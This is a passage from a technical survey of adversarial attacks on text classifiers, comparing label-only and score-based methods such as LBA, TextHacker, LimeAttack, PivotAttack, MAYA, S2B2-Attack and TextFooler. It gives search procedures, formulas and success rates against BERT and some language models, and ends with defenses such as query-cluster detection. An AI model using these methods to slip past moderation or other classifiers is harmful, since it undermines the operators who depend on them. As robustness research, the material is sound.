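For each word that remains changed, HQA-Attack tries five random synonyms and keeps the most similar one that leaves the label wrong. It then compares this word with five of the word's synonyms, using only similarity scores, to estimate which direction in the vector space raises similarity, and looks for a synonym in that direction that keeps the wrong label. The search uses labels only to filter candidates and keeps no record of the failures. If three attempts from the same text bring no improvement, the attack goes back to one of its last few texts.

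Both groups removed parts of their attacks and measured the semantic similarity that remained. The victim was a convolutional classifier.

| Dataset | Attack | Random start | Without restoring words | Random instead of chosen synonyms | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | LeapAttack | 18.0% | 63.5% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| MR | HQA-Attack | 18.2% | 74.4% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| AG News | LeapAttack | 30.4% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
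| AG News | HQA-Attack | 30.5% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| Yelp | LeapAttack | 17.3% | 59.4% | 78.3% | 86.2% |
| Yelp | HQA-Attack | 18.3% | 71.6% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDB | LeapAttack | 34.2% | 69.1% | 89.1% | 92.9% |
| IMDB | HQA-Attack | 35.0% | 72.9% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

On long reviews, restoration contributes most to performance. HQA-Attack loses 20 points on IMDB without it, but less than one point when random choice among synonyms that keep the wrong label replaces the vector calculations. Those calculations matter more in LeapAttack, though still less than restoration on Yelp and IMDB. On the short MR texts, neither part makes much difference to HQA-Attack.

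How these attacks compare depends on who ran the tests. Ye and colleagues report 68.0% similarity for LeapAttack against BERT on MR after 750 queries. Liu and colleagues report 61.6% for the same attack, dataset and type of classifier with 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues' own attack reached 74.2%, which is about 6 points above the first LeapAttack figure and 13 above the second.

### LBA's acceptance rule

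According to *LBA*, all these searches settle one position, move on to the next and seldom return, so they miss changes that work only in combination. LBA instead uses random sampling, starting from a misclassified text made by random substitutions. It repeatedly picks one of the substituted positions, proposes a random synonym there, and decides by chance whether to query the classifier with the result. It can return to any of these positions at any time.

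The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. For a current text x* and a proposed text x′, LBA computes

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x* | x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′ | x*)])

It then draws a random number between 0 and a constant β and accepts the proposal if the number is below α. It queries the victim classifier only with accepted proposals.

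The function π(x′) is the product of two scores. One is a quality score that combines similarity, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. The other is a weight for the position j that the proposal changes:

A(x′) = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t))

Here f(j) counts how often position j has figured in a misclassified text, and the sum runs over all positions t. In a three-word text whose positions have counts of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 23.80, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. In a 20-word text where the other 17 positions have counts of 0, each of those positions adds 1 to the sum, and the first three weights fall to about 0.49, 0.07 and 0.02.

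The acceptance rule depends on the ratio of two weights, so the other positions do not affect it. Suppose the last accepted change was at the position with a count of 3 and the proposal is to change the one with a count of 0. If the two texts have equal quality and similarity and β is 1, LBA accepts the proposal about one time in 20. When the gap in counts reaches 10, it accepts about one in 22,000. An early run of successes at one position can therefore prevent changes at the others, although LBA is meant to keep all combinations possible. Positions that the random start did not change can never change.

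The factors g depend on similarity. As printed, their ratio is exp(Sim(x, x*) − Sim(x, x′)), which lowers the chance of accepting a text closer to the original, by about 10% when similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The quality score raises that chance, so the net effect depends on the score's settings. *LBA* also cites the guarantee that Metropolis–Hastings sampling converges, but this concerns very long runs and offers little assurance for a search that has to stop after a few hundred queries.

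When the classifier mislabels an accepted proposal, LBA updates the counts, tries to restore more of the original words and keeps the best text found so far. *LBA* reports better results than earlier label-only attacks on all its measures, across four datasets and six classifiers, from BERT to GPT-4o.

The counts are ambiguous because a swap can raise the count for its position without contributing to the misclassification. If the word "spotless" alone keeps the review's label wrong, swapping "funny" for "comical" still produces another misclassified text and raises the count for the position of "funny".

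### TextHacker's learned word weights

Yu and colleagues had interpreted the same kind of answer in the opposite way. If a swap leaves the label wrong, TextHacker treats the position as having little importance and becomes more likely to restore the original word there. If the swap brings back the correct label, it treats the position as important.

Like the genetic search, TextHacker begins with a random misclassified text. It keeps a table with a weight for every word and each of its four nearest synonyms, all starting at zero. At each step it picks up to five changed positions, preferring those with low total weight, and replaces each word with the original or another synonym, preferring words with high weight. It then submits the new text and updates the table:

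| Label after the swap | Weight of the new word | Weight of the old word | Total weight of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| still wrong | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| correct again | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

If "flawless" replaces "spotless" and the label stays wrong, "flawless" gains 0.5, "spotless" loses 1 and the position as a whole loses 0.5. The search discards any text that regains the correct label, but still records the result in the table. None of the four searches from Maheshwary's to HQA-Attack builds such a record.

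The main difficulty is that when one step changes five words, all five receive the same kind of update, even if only one affected the label. Yu and colleagues also found that large gaps between weights distort the probabilities and can trap the search. They therefore pass the weights through a sigmoid, which flattens out at high values. Weights of 3 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.5, a ratio of about 2, whereas LBA's exponential gives a ratio of about 20.

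Yu and colleagues tested the value of this memory by attacking BERT on IMDB with 2,000 queries, counting an attack as successful only if it changed at most about a quarter of the words. Adding the weight table nearly halved the share of words changed, from 6.2% to 3.4%, but raised the success rate only from 79.6% to 81.5%. In one MR review, the learned weights also identified the same most important words as BERT's probabilities did.

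TextHacker changed fewer words than the genetic search, but its texts were less similar to the originals (82.3% against 84.9%) because it minimises the number of changes and does not use similarity scores during the search. On Amazon's sentiment service, it succeeded on 75% of 20 reviews and the two older attacks on 65% each, a difference of only two reviews.

### Fitting a linear model to the labels

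Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *LimeAttack* (2024), stayed with the original text. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so their attack hides several words at random and repeats this once for each word in the text. It then fits a linear model to the returned labels:

g(X) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ · I(word i is visible)

The indicator I is 1 if the word is visible and 0 if a mask hides it. A large θᵢ means the classifier tends to keep the correct label when word i is visible, so the attack changes that word early. The technique comes from LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier.

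Each query gives a label for one combination of visible words, and the attack stores the information from these labels in the fitted parameters. A 20-word text yields 20 labels for 21 parameters, too few to determine them without further assumptions, so the fitting procedure also penalises nonzero parameters. If every masked version keeps the original label, all the θᵢ can be zero, and the attack then has no ranking of the words. The model also assumes that the effects of words add up, which fails for a phrase such as "not bad".

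LIME normally gives more weight to masked versions that resemble the original. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, this weighting has almost no effect, because the distance d lies between 0 and 1 and the kernel width is 25. Every weight exp(−d²/25²) therefore lies between 0.998 and 1.

The attack then uses beam search to replace the top-ranked words, keeping several partly changed texts at each step. None of these texts has changed the label yet, so labels cannot be used to rank them. Zhu and colleagues keep a mixture of the texts most similar to the original, the least similar and some chosen at random. On MR, with a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of texts using this mixture, compared with 35.8% when it kept only the most similar ones. The least similar texts presumably help because they may be closer to the decision boundary.

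Ranking the words raised the success rate more than TextHacker's memory did. With the same budget, choosing words at random reduced the success rate from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. Most of the successes therefore did not depend on the ranking.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the attacks with only 100 queries and counted a success only if fewer than 10% of the words had changed. These are the success rates against BERT:

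| Attack | MR | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 26.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| TextHoaxer | 27.0% | 24.9% | 9.8% |
| LeapAttack | 26.5% | 26.1% | 13.7% |
| TextHacker | 26.5% | 25.4% | 12.9% |
| LimeAttack | 29.2% | 27.8% | 14.6% |

LimeAttack leads by about one to two points. All the rates are far below those in papers with larger query budgets and looser limits. A misclassified text with too many changed words counts as a failure here, so an outside-in attack has 100 queries both to find a wrong label and to bring the text back close to the original.

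The same paper includes an early test of LimeAttack on large language models that classified 100 film reviews without task-specific training. The attack succeeded on 61% of texts against GPT-3 and 25% against the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT, both of which are now several generations old.

### PivotAttack's search for words that hold the label

PivotAttack (2026) also starts from the original but tests groups of words. For a group S, it defines the retention probability

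p_S = P(f(z) = f(x))

where z is a version of the text that keeps every word in S and hides others at random. If p_S is close to 1, the words in S are enough to hold the label in place. The attack looks for the smallest group whose retention probability exceeds a threshold τ, then replaces the words in that group.

Before it does so, PivotAttack submits some randomly masked versions of the text. If nearly all of them keep the label, it stops there to save the remaining queries. Otherwise it builds the group one word at a time. In the paper's example, from MR, the text is "shaping one great character interaction throughline". "Great" has the highest retention probability of the single words, but that probability is below the threshold. Adding "character" raises it above the threshold, so these two words become the targets.

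Measuring every possible group equally well would waste queries on hopeless ones. PivotAttack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate group is a machine, one query is one play, and the play pays out if the label stays the same. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, works as follows:

1. It estimates p_S for every candidate group from a few masked versions.
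2. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for each estimate.
3. It divides the groups into those estimated above τ and those below it.
4. It submits another masked version for the group above τ with the lowest lower bound, and one for the group below τ with the highest upper bound.
5. It repeats this until the two bounds no longer overlap by more than a set tolerance.

The queries thus go to the groups that the algorithm could most easily have put on the wrong side. The bounds contain all values q that satisfy d(p, q) < β/N, where p is the observed share of unchanged labels, N is the number of queries for that group and β sets the confidence level. The distance d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

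d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a group has kept the label in all N of its queries, then p = 1 and d is −log q. In the initial screening, β is −log δ, where δ is the accepted risk of error, so the lower bound is δ^(1/N). For δ = 0.05, ten unchanged labels in a row show only that the retention probability is above 0.74. Raising that bound to 0.90 takes about 30 unchanged labels. The main search uses a larger β, so it needs even more.

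A budget of 100 queries cannot provide this for every word. If half of it went to the bandit, a 20-word text would get an average of 2.5 queries per word, even if the group needed only one word. PivotAttack therefore sets a quota and, when it runs out, picks the group with the best estimate so far. The algorithm's formal guarantee then no longer applies, though the method still allocates queries better than an equal division would. If replacing the chosen words fails, the attack uses the estimates to rank the other words and continues down the list.

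A more basic difficulty is that a group of words can be enough to keep the label without being necessary. In a review that calls a film both "perfect" and "wonderful", either word alone may keep the label positive when the attack hides the rest. PivotAttack might then choose and replace "perfect", but "wonderful" would still keep the label positive. It also extends only the best group at each step, so it can miss a pair of words that are weak individually but strong together. Keeping several groups at each step would reduce this risk, but *PivotAttack* notes that it would require more queries.

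*PivotAttack* reports that, with 100 queries per text, its attack best balanced a high success rate against few changed words among eight label-only attacks, including the genetic search, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker and LimeAttack. The attacked models ranged from small convolutional networks to language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 were highly vulnerable when they classified texts without task-specific training. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was more robust, but PivotAttack was still the most successful attack against it and used queries more efficiently than the other attacks.

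These results extend the evidence beyond BERT, but a language model with 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards. The comparison also leaves out HQA-Attack and LBA, so it does not show whether starting from the original text is better than the strongest searches that work back from a misclassified text.

### Compared with generators that discard failures

Zhao's simple GAN search and SCPN learn almost nothing from a failed sentence. Language-model attackers receive their failed rewrites as feedback, but have no separate record of which word or phrase caused the failure.

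LimeAttack and PivotAttack use some queries that are not meant to fool the classifier. The label of a masked sentence, for example, helps locate the words worth changing. A generator could also submit such queries, then instruct a language model to rephrase the parts that keep the label from changing. Applying the labels to the rewritten sentences is harder, because a new sentence may have no counterpart to the phrase that an earlier query tested.

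Most generators stop at the first text that changes the label, though Zhao's hybrid search continues. An outside-in search uses that text as its starting point and spends its remaining queries undoing changes. Synonym substitution uses labels more efficiently than the generators do, but it has fewer texts to choose from. If no combination of synonyms changes the label, a more efficient search cannot help, but a new sentence structure might.

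The one direct comparison in these papers is unreliable. Maheshwary and colleagues list success rates on SNLI of 69.6% for the GAN attack and 96.6% for their own, both against the InferSent classifier. Zhao and colleagues did not attack InferSent and reported no success rate. They did report a test accuracy of 69.60% for their LSTM, so the 69.6% may be an accuracy copied by mistake.

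## What class probabilities would add

An attack may run without class probabilities because the service does not return them or because the attack does not use them. The genetic search, TextHacker, LBA and the GAN attack would submit the same texts even if the service returned every score.

When a classifier withholds class probabilities, the loss to attackers is the gap between the best possible attack that uses probabilities and the best possible attack that uses only labels. The loss to a particular attack from ignoring probabilities is separate. It depends on the attack's design, and researchers can measure it by giving that attack the probabilities. Published experiments come closer to measuring the second loss than the first.

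### Two failures with the same label

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.97 for one failed candidate and 0.52 for another. A label-only search cannot distinguish them, but their losses, as defined in the first section, are 3.48 and 0.08.

If 2% of a generator's candidates fool the classifier and each draw is independent, an attacker needs 1/0.02 = 50 queries on average. The number varies widely. The chance of a success within 50 queries is 64%, and a 95% chance takes 149 queries. The average information in each label is

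H(0.02) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

Most of this average comes from the rare successes, which carry 5.6 bits each, while a failure carries only 0.03. A probability rounded to two decimal places can take 101 values, so it could carry up to 6.7 bits. Real scores carry less because they cluster near 0 and 1.

Class probabilities reduce the number of queries only if the attacker uses them to choose what to submit next. If the attacker keeps drawing independent candidates, each with a 2% chance of success, the fiftieth still has a 2% chance whatever the first 49 scored.

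### Starting again from the best failure

A score-based attacker can rank the failed candidates and generate new ones from the best. Suppose the attacker tries up to 20 candidates, stopping if one succeeds. If all fail, the attacker repeatedly rewrites the one with the lowest true-class probability, and each rewrite has a 10% chance of success. The first stage takes 16.6 queries on average and fails 67% of the time, in which case the second stage takes another ten on average. The expected total is about 23 queries, compared with 50 using labels alone.

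The saving depends on the jump from 2% to 10%, which is an assumption about text. If rewrites of a near miss succeed no more often than rewrites of other failures, the ranking saves nothing.

The assumption holds well for images. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that picks a direction, uses the confidence scores to check whether it points towards or away from the decision boundary, and adds or subtracts a step accordingly. A step can be made small enough that its effect is predictable, which isn't possible when swapping words.

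An attacker can also rank candidates using only labels, by choosing the right place to query. *ADBA* (2024), another image attack, compares two directions of change at the same distance from the original. If only one of the two images fools the classifier, its direction is better, and the attacker doesn't have to locate the boundary exactly. If both fool it or both fail, the attacker has to try another distance. A sentence attack could do the same with latent codes, though two sentences decoded from codes at equal distances may have little in common.

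LBA gets more information from each label because it searches where labels vary. In a test on MR, 28.84% of the texts it submitted while improving a misclassified text were also misclassified, so each label carried about 0.87 bits, six times as much as in the example above. Searches that start from a misclassified text therefore have less to gain from scores than searches that start from the original.

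### MAYA: scores that choose among finished sentences

Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, built an attack that does start again from the best failure. MAYA combines paraphrasing with word substitution and works in rounds:

1. A parser divides the sentence into phrases. Paraphrase models rewrite each phrase, and also the whole sentence, while the rest of the text stays the same. MAYA drops rewrites that add grammatical errors and prefers those closest in meaning to the original. It also makes one candidate per word by masking that word.
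2. MAYA submits all these candidates. If any paraphrase fools the victim, it returns the one most similar to the original.
3. If no candidate fools the victim, MAYA keeps the one that lowered the true-class probability most. When this is a masked sentence, a language model proposes ten words for the gap and MAYA queries the results. The best failure then becomes the starting text for the next round.

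Submitting every candidate to the victim takes many queries. To reduce the number, Chen and colleagues trained an agent, a BERT model that predicts which candidate MAYA would pick. They ran MAYA against a local classifier with the same architecture as the victim and trained the agent on MAYA's choices. During the real attack, the agent ranks the candidates without querying the victim, and the attacker submits only the top-ranked one.

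The score-based and label-only versions of the agent differ in one step. When the agent chooses a masked sentence and none of the ten words changes the label, the score-based version continues with the word that lowered the true-class probability most. The label-only version continues with the sentence least similar to the original, on the assumption that a bigger change is closer to changing the label.

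The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. MNLI is the entailment dataset mentioned earlier. All three versions make their paraphrases by back-translation.

| Dataset | MAYA, scores in every round | Agent, scores | Agent, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8% (72) | 94.4% (18) | 94.9% (22) |
| MNLI | 90.6% (79) | 85.4% (27) | 76.0% (28) |
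| AG News | 82.6% (249) | 81.0% (42) | 80.6% (65) |

Access to the victim's probabilities made almost no difference to the agent's success on SST-2 and AG News, but raised it by 9 points on MNLI. Chen and colleagues also attacked an LSTM and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. Across all nine combinations of dataset and victim, the score-based agent beat the label-only agent by an average of 4.4 points.

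This comparison is close but narrow. The label-only agent does not receive the victim's probabilities, but it learned its choices from an attack that used the local classifier's probabilities. Before training, with random initial weights, the score-based agent succeeded on only 74.2% of SST-2 texts, compared with 94.4% after training. The comparison therefore shows what the victim's scores add in one step of an attack that has already learned from another model's scores.

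### S2B2-Attack: scores that shift the generator

According to Moraffah and Liu, whole-sentence attacks neglect probabilities because the generated sentences have no defined relation to one another and the searches only accept or reject them. They consider MAYA still limited because it uses scores to choose a sentence but not to generate the next one.

Moraffah and Liu avoid both problems by searching over distributions of sentences. Their attack, S2B2-Attack, uses the autoencoder OPTIMUS, which has a BERT encoder and a GPT-2 decoder. The encoder turns the original sentence into a latent code z₀. Adding random noise δ to z₀ and decoding the result gives a candidate. The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², so each value of μ defines a different distribution of candidates, and μ can be changed by small amounts, which isn't possible with a sentence.

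The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It draws 20 noise vectors, adds each to z₀ and decodes 20 sentences.
2. It submits them and computes a loss for each from the returned probabilities.
3. It moves μ towards the noise vectors with low losses and away from those with high ones.
4. It repeats this for up to 50 rounds, or 1,000 queries.

The loss for a candidate x′ is

L′(x′) = L(x′) + λ · (1 − BERTScore(x, x′))

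where L is the loss from the first section and the second term penalises changes in meaning. Raising λ makes the candidates more similar to the original and lowers the success rate. Moraffah and Liu found the best balance at λ = 0.5 or 1.

The update in step 3 comes from a method called natural evolution strategies, which estimates a gradient from sampled losses and needs no access to the inside of the victim. For normally distributed noise and P candidates it is

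μ ← μ − η · (1/P) Σ L′(x′ᵢ) · (δᵢ − μ)/σ²

In an example with one coordinate, two candidates, σ = 1 and no similarity term, the candidate with true-class probability 0.52 lies one unit above μ and the one with 0.97 lies one unit below. The average is ½ × (0.08 × 1 + 3.48 × (−1)) = −1.70, so with the paper's learning rate η of 0.01, μ rises by 0.017 towards the better candidate. A label-only attacker would have to give both failures the same loss, so the two terms would cancel and μ would not move.

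μ cannot move far under the reported settings. Moraffah and Liu set σ² to 1, so the exact gradient cannot be longer than the standard deviation of the losses. If that deviation is 2, each round moves μ by at most 0.02, apart from random drift, and 50 rounds move it by at most 1. The noise already varies by that much in every direction. Part of the search's success may therefore come from the sheer number of sentences it tries.

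To prepare the attack, Moraffah and Liu also fine-tuned OPTIMUS on each dataset's training set, which they list as a limitation. An attacker would need similar text.

### Six attacks on the same classifiers

Moraffah and Liu compared S2B2-Attack with five others on news items and on two sets of reviews. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Attack | Feedback used | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
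| S2B2-Attack | Probabilities | 81.2% | 62.2% | 66.9% |
| MAYA | Probabilities | 75.2% | 54.7% | 52.8% |
| MAYA | Labels | 71.3% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| GAN attack | Labels | 70.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% |
| SynPG | None | 66.8% | 35.1% | 45.1% |
| SCPN | None | 63.4% | 38.2% | 48.2% |

The results against RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model, are similar. Across the three victim models, S2B2-Attack beat the label-only version of MAYA by an average of 14 points. S2B2-Attack also produced the most fluent sentences and, by embedding similarity, the closest to the originals.

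On Yelp, the GAN attack, which uses labels, did worse against all three victims than SCPN and SynPG, which use no feedback. This contradicts Moraffah and Liu's claim that attacks that use labels outperform those that use no feedback. However, the GAN attack came from the OpenAttack library, whose default mode submits a single sentence, so it may have had almost no chance to benefit from labels. The label-only MAYA beat SCPN by less than one point against BERT on Yelp.

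Moraffah and Liu also used a sentence-only version of MAYA to match the other attacks, and this version is much weaker. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on SST-2, MAYA fooled BERT 98.8% of the time with phrases and words together but only 51.9% with phrases alone. The gap between the two versions of MAYA is more informative than the gap between MAYA and S2B2-Attack. Against BERT, the two versions of MAYA differ by 4 to 5 points on each dataset, close to the 4.4 points between the two versions of the agent.

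### Changing only the feedback

The six attacks differ in how they generate sentences and in what feedback they use. In a second experiment, again with BERT as the victim, Moraffah and Liu set out to keep the generator fixed and vary the feedback.

| Generator | Dataset | No feedback | Labels | Scores choose a sentence | Scores shift the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMUS | AG News | 69.1% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
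| OPTIMUS | IMDB | 40.1% | 45.9% | 52.3% | 62.2% |
| GAN | AG News | 62.9% | 70.2% | 73.1% | not tested |
| GAN | IMDB | 38.9% | 44.6% | 57.4% | not tested |
| Paraphrases | AG News | 63.4% | 68.1% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Paraphrases | IMDB | 38.2% | 42.9% | 54.7% | not tested |

The success rate rises from left to right in every row. With OPTIMUS, making full use of scores instead of labels adds 6 points on AG News and 16 on IMDB. Most of this gain comes from shifting the distribution rather than from choosing a sentence, which supports the paper's main argument.

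The paper does not fully explain the middle columns. Because IMDB has only two classes, if a fixed list of candidates contains a misclassified one, the candidate with the lowest true-class probability is also misclassified. An attacker who submits the whole list and reads only labels would therefore succeed on the same texts. The 12-point gain for paraphrases on IMDB must come from further rounds that build on the best failed candidate, or from more queries.

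The number of queries is the main unknown. Moraffah and Liu report a limit of 1,000 queries for S2B2-Attack but no limits for the other searches. With OPTIMUS on AG News, the search without feedback fooled BERT on 69.1% of texts. If an attempt were equally likely to succeed on every text, two independent attempts would fool BERT on 90% of them, but the label-only search did so on only 75.4%. Either almost no candidates fool BERT for some texts, or the label-only search made few attempts.

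Two sets of figures also conflict with the description of the experiment. The paraphrase results without feedback match those of SCPN to the last digit, including the similarity scores, although Moraffah and Liu say they used MAYA's paraphrases. They also say they removed the similarity penalty from every method, but the results in the last column are identical to those of the full S2B2-Attack. The methods in at least one comparison therefore seem to differ in something besides the feedback.

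The entries for the GAN are missing because Moraffah and Liu consider its sentences a discrete set. But the attack by Zhao and colleagues also adds noise to latent codes, and the same update could in principle shift that noise. Moraffah and Liu also raise a better objection, that meaning drifts between a GAN's nearby codes.

### TextFooler against label-only attacks with equal budgets

An experiment in *LBA* seems to suggest the opposite, since label-only attacks beat score-based attacks, which use probabilities. TextFooler was the stronger of the two score-based attacks in most of its tests with larger budgets. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler as a simple baseline.

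TextFooler uses scores twice. The first use is the ranking by word deletion described in the first section, which gives each word w an importance score

I(w) = p_y(x) − p_y(x without w)

where p_y is the probability of the true class. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. It then takes the words in order of importance and finds up to 50 synonyms for each, dropping those with the wrong part of speech and those that make the sentence too dissimilar. If a synonym changes the label, the attack ends, and it returns the most similar text among the successes. Otherwise TextFooler keeps the synonym that gives the true class the lowest probability and goes on to the next word.

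TextFooler depends heavily on its word ranking. With the ranking, it reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, and on AG News to 12.5%. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random and changed the same share of them, accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. The random version still used scores to choose synonyms, so the difference comes from the ranking alone.

*LBA* gave TextFooler and five label-only attacks the same number of queries on 500 texts from each of four datasets. These are the success rates against BERT with the smallest and largest budgets:

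| Dataset | Smallest budget | TextFooler | Label-only attacks | Largest budget | TextFooler | Label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.69% | 90.66% | 150 | 73.24% | 94.61% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.10% | 77.97% | 300 | 55.93% | 87.71% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.24% | 97.13% | 600 | 80.08% | 99.59% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.30% | 87.31% | 1,000 | 75.00% | 93.28% |

TextFooler uses one query per word before it submits its first real candidate. This takes 20 of the 50 queries on an average MR text and 152 of the 200 on an average Yelp review. The remaining queries may cover the synonyms of only one or two words.

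The query budgets also put TextFooler at a disadvantage. *LBA* based them on the average number of queries that TextFooler needed, but the smallest is at most about half that average. In the original experiments on BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries on MR, 357 on AG News, 827 on Yelp and 1,134 on IMDB, all above even the largest budgets. Against weaker classifiers, which took fewer queries to fool, TextFooler did nearly as well as the label-only attacks. With 300 queries on AG News it did slightly better, fooling a convolutional classifier on 89.21% of texts, compared with 88.33% for the label-only attacks.

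### One random start for every label-only attack

The label-only column has one figure per budget because all five attacks share the random start described earlier, and their success depends only on that start. The 90.66% on MR is therefore the success rate of random substitution and does not measure how well LBA or HQA-Attack uses labels.

Random substitution succeeds so often partly because it has no similarity requirement, while TextFooler rejects any synonym that changes the sentence too much. With 50 queries on MR, the genetic search's successful texts still differed from the originals in 31% of their words. Under the stricter 10% limit that Zhu and colleagues set, no label-only attack reached a 30% success rate on MR.

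Comparing success and the amount of change together is fairer. On Yelp with 600 queries, LBA succeeded on 99.59% of texts and changed 6.59% of the words on average, while TextFooler succeeded on 80.08% and changed 8.31%. LBA's texts were also slightly more similar to the originals (0.942 against 0.938).

Each attack's average includes only its own successes, so these averages cover different texts. TextFooler's successes are presumably the easier texts, which need few changes. When the budget on MR grew from 50 to 150 queries, the share of words that TextFooler changed rose from 11.39% to 14.89%, because harder texts entered the average. LBA's share fell from 14.03% to 12.05%, because it uses the extra queries to restore original words.

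With 50 queries, TextFooler seems to change fewer words than LBA on MR, but its figure covers only 13.69% of the texts. *LBA* therefore leaves an attack out of the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20 points below the others. On Yelp with 600 queries, TextFooler is just within this limit. The selection effect still favours TextFooler there, so LBA's advantage on Yelp is probably larger than the difference in averages. Comparing the attacks only on texts where both succeed would show whether it is.

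LBA was the only label-only attack that changed fewer words than TextFooler on Yelp with that budget. The other four changed between 11.33% and 20.16% of words. The evidence that label-only attacks can beat score-based ones on quality in this setting therefore comes from one attack, tested by the team that designed it.

### Why better information can give a worse attack

Since the label is simply the most probable class, an attacker who sees all the probabilities can run any label-only attack unchanged. Let V_score(q) be the highest success rate that any attack can reach with q queries and probabilities, and V_label(q) the highest with q queries and labels. For the same candidates and the same definition of success,

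V_score(q) ≥ V_label(q)

TextFooler's 13.69% does not contradict this, because TextFooler is just one score-based attack and a poor choice for 50 queries. With that budget, an attacker who has class probabilities could use LBA instead.

An attacker who sees class probabilities could also improve LBA. Suppose a misclassified review has several changed words, and restoring "warm" leaves the probability of the wrong class at 0.95, while restoring "funny" leaves it at 0.55. Both versions still have the wrong label, so LBA gets the same answer for each. The probabilities suggest that the attacker could restore "warm" and at least one more original word, while restoring "funny" would probably leave no room for another.

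TextFooler stops at its first success, even if it has queries left. Like a label-only attack, it could use those queries to restore original words, which needs only labels. Some of LBA's lead on quality may come from this difference in design.

The experiments of Moraffah and Liu suggest that a given sentence generator does better with scores, while those in *LBA* show that a good label-only search can beat a score-based attack that uses its queries inefficiently. These findings are compatible, but neither set of experiments measures V_score − V_label, which is how much an attacker loses when probabilities are withheld. Adding scores to LBA and repeating the test with the same texts and budgets would give a better estimate.

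### Saturated and distorted scores

Scores help less when the classifier is almost certain about every candidate. Suppose two failed candidates have true-class probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999. A service that rounds to two decimal places returns 1.00 for both, which helps the attacker no more than labels would. If the service returns all the digits, the logarithmic loss separates the candidates clearly, at 6.9 and 9.2.

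Even exact scores may not show in advance that a substitution will change the predicted label, as when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect" in the example from Morris and colleagues. In such a case, an attack that uses the scores to choose each step has no guidance, and random substitution may succeed just as quickly.

A defender can also make the scores misleading. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) presents AdvFooler, a defence that randomises the classifier's internal representation of a text. This disturbs the confidence scores, so MAYA may build its next round on the wrong candidate. In one example, the defence made MAYA choose the last paraphrase on its list instead of the first. A search that uses only labels should be affected less, as long as the noise rarely changes the label.

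This weakness of score-based attacks has been one argument for label-only attacks from early on. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that finds a heavily changed image that the model mislabels, then reduces the change. The paper lists greater robustness to simple defences among the attack's advantages.

### Whether withholding probabilities protects a service

Some attacks, including TextFooler and S2B2-Attack, cannot run as designed if the operator returns only labels. The attacker can switch to another method, and the disadvantage seems modest. Against BERT, the label-only version of MAYA's agent needed 7% more queries than the score-based version on MNLI, 19% more on SST-2 and 55% more on AG News. Its success rate was at most 9 points lower. In Moraffah and Liu's test, even the attacks that used no feedback fooled BERT on about two-thirds of the AG News texts.

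Attackers can also construct a rough score from labels. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, mentions an attack that replaces the missing probability with a discretised score. For text, an attacker could submit many random variations of a candidate and count how many the victim mislabels. PivotAttack similarly estimates how often a group of words keeps the label unchanged.

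The count can take many values, so it can rank two failed candidates, but it requires many queries. If the true share is one half, 25 variations give a standard error of 10 percentage points. An attacker who uses 25 queries to rank each candidate would use up a budget of 1,000 queries after 40 candidates. Withholding scores is therefore more useful with a strict query limit than alone.

Returning only labels also makes the classifier less useful to honest customers. A moderation customer may want to remove comments that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, which is impossible without scores. The arrangement in Saxena's argument avoids this problem because the paying customer sees the scores, while the people who post comments do not.

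A service can also look for clusters of similar queries, whether or not it returns scores. According to *Blacklight*, even the most efficient black-box attacks on images sent thousands of queries for one adversarial example, nearly all of them slight changes to the same picture. Text attacks use fewer queries. The label-only agent needed 22 on SST-2 and LBA can work with 50, but these are still near-copies of one text. The sentences of S2B2-Attack may be harder to match because OPTIMUS writes each one from scratch, though there can be up to 1,000 of them.

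Moraffah and Liu claim that current defences would not detect their attack, because word-substitution attacks with similar budgets go undetected. They did not test the attack against any defence.

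## Using a local model in place of the missing probabilities

An attacker who cannot see the victim's probabilities can train another classifier for the same task and use its probabilities instead. Because the attacker owns this substitute, they can also compute its gradients and query it without the victim's operator seeing. They then query the victim only to check finished candidates, and some attacks skip this check. LimeAttack also fits a local model, but it fits a new one for each text using the victim's labels.

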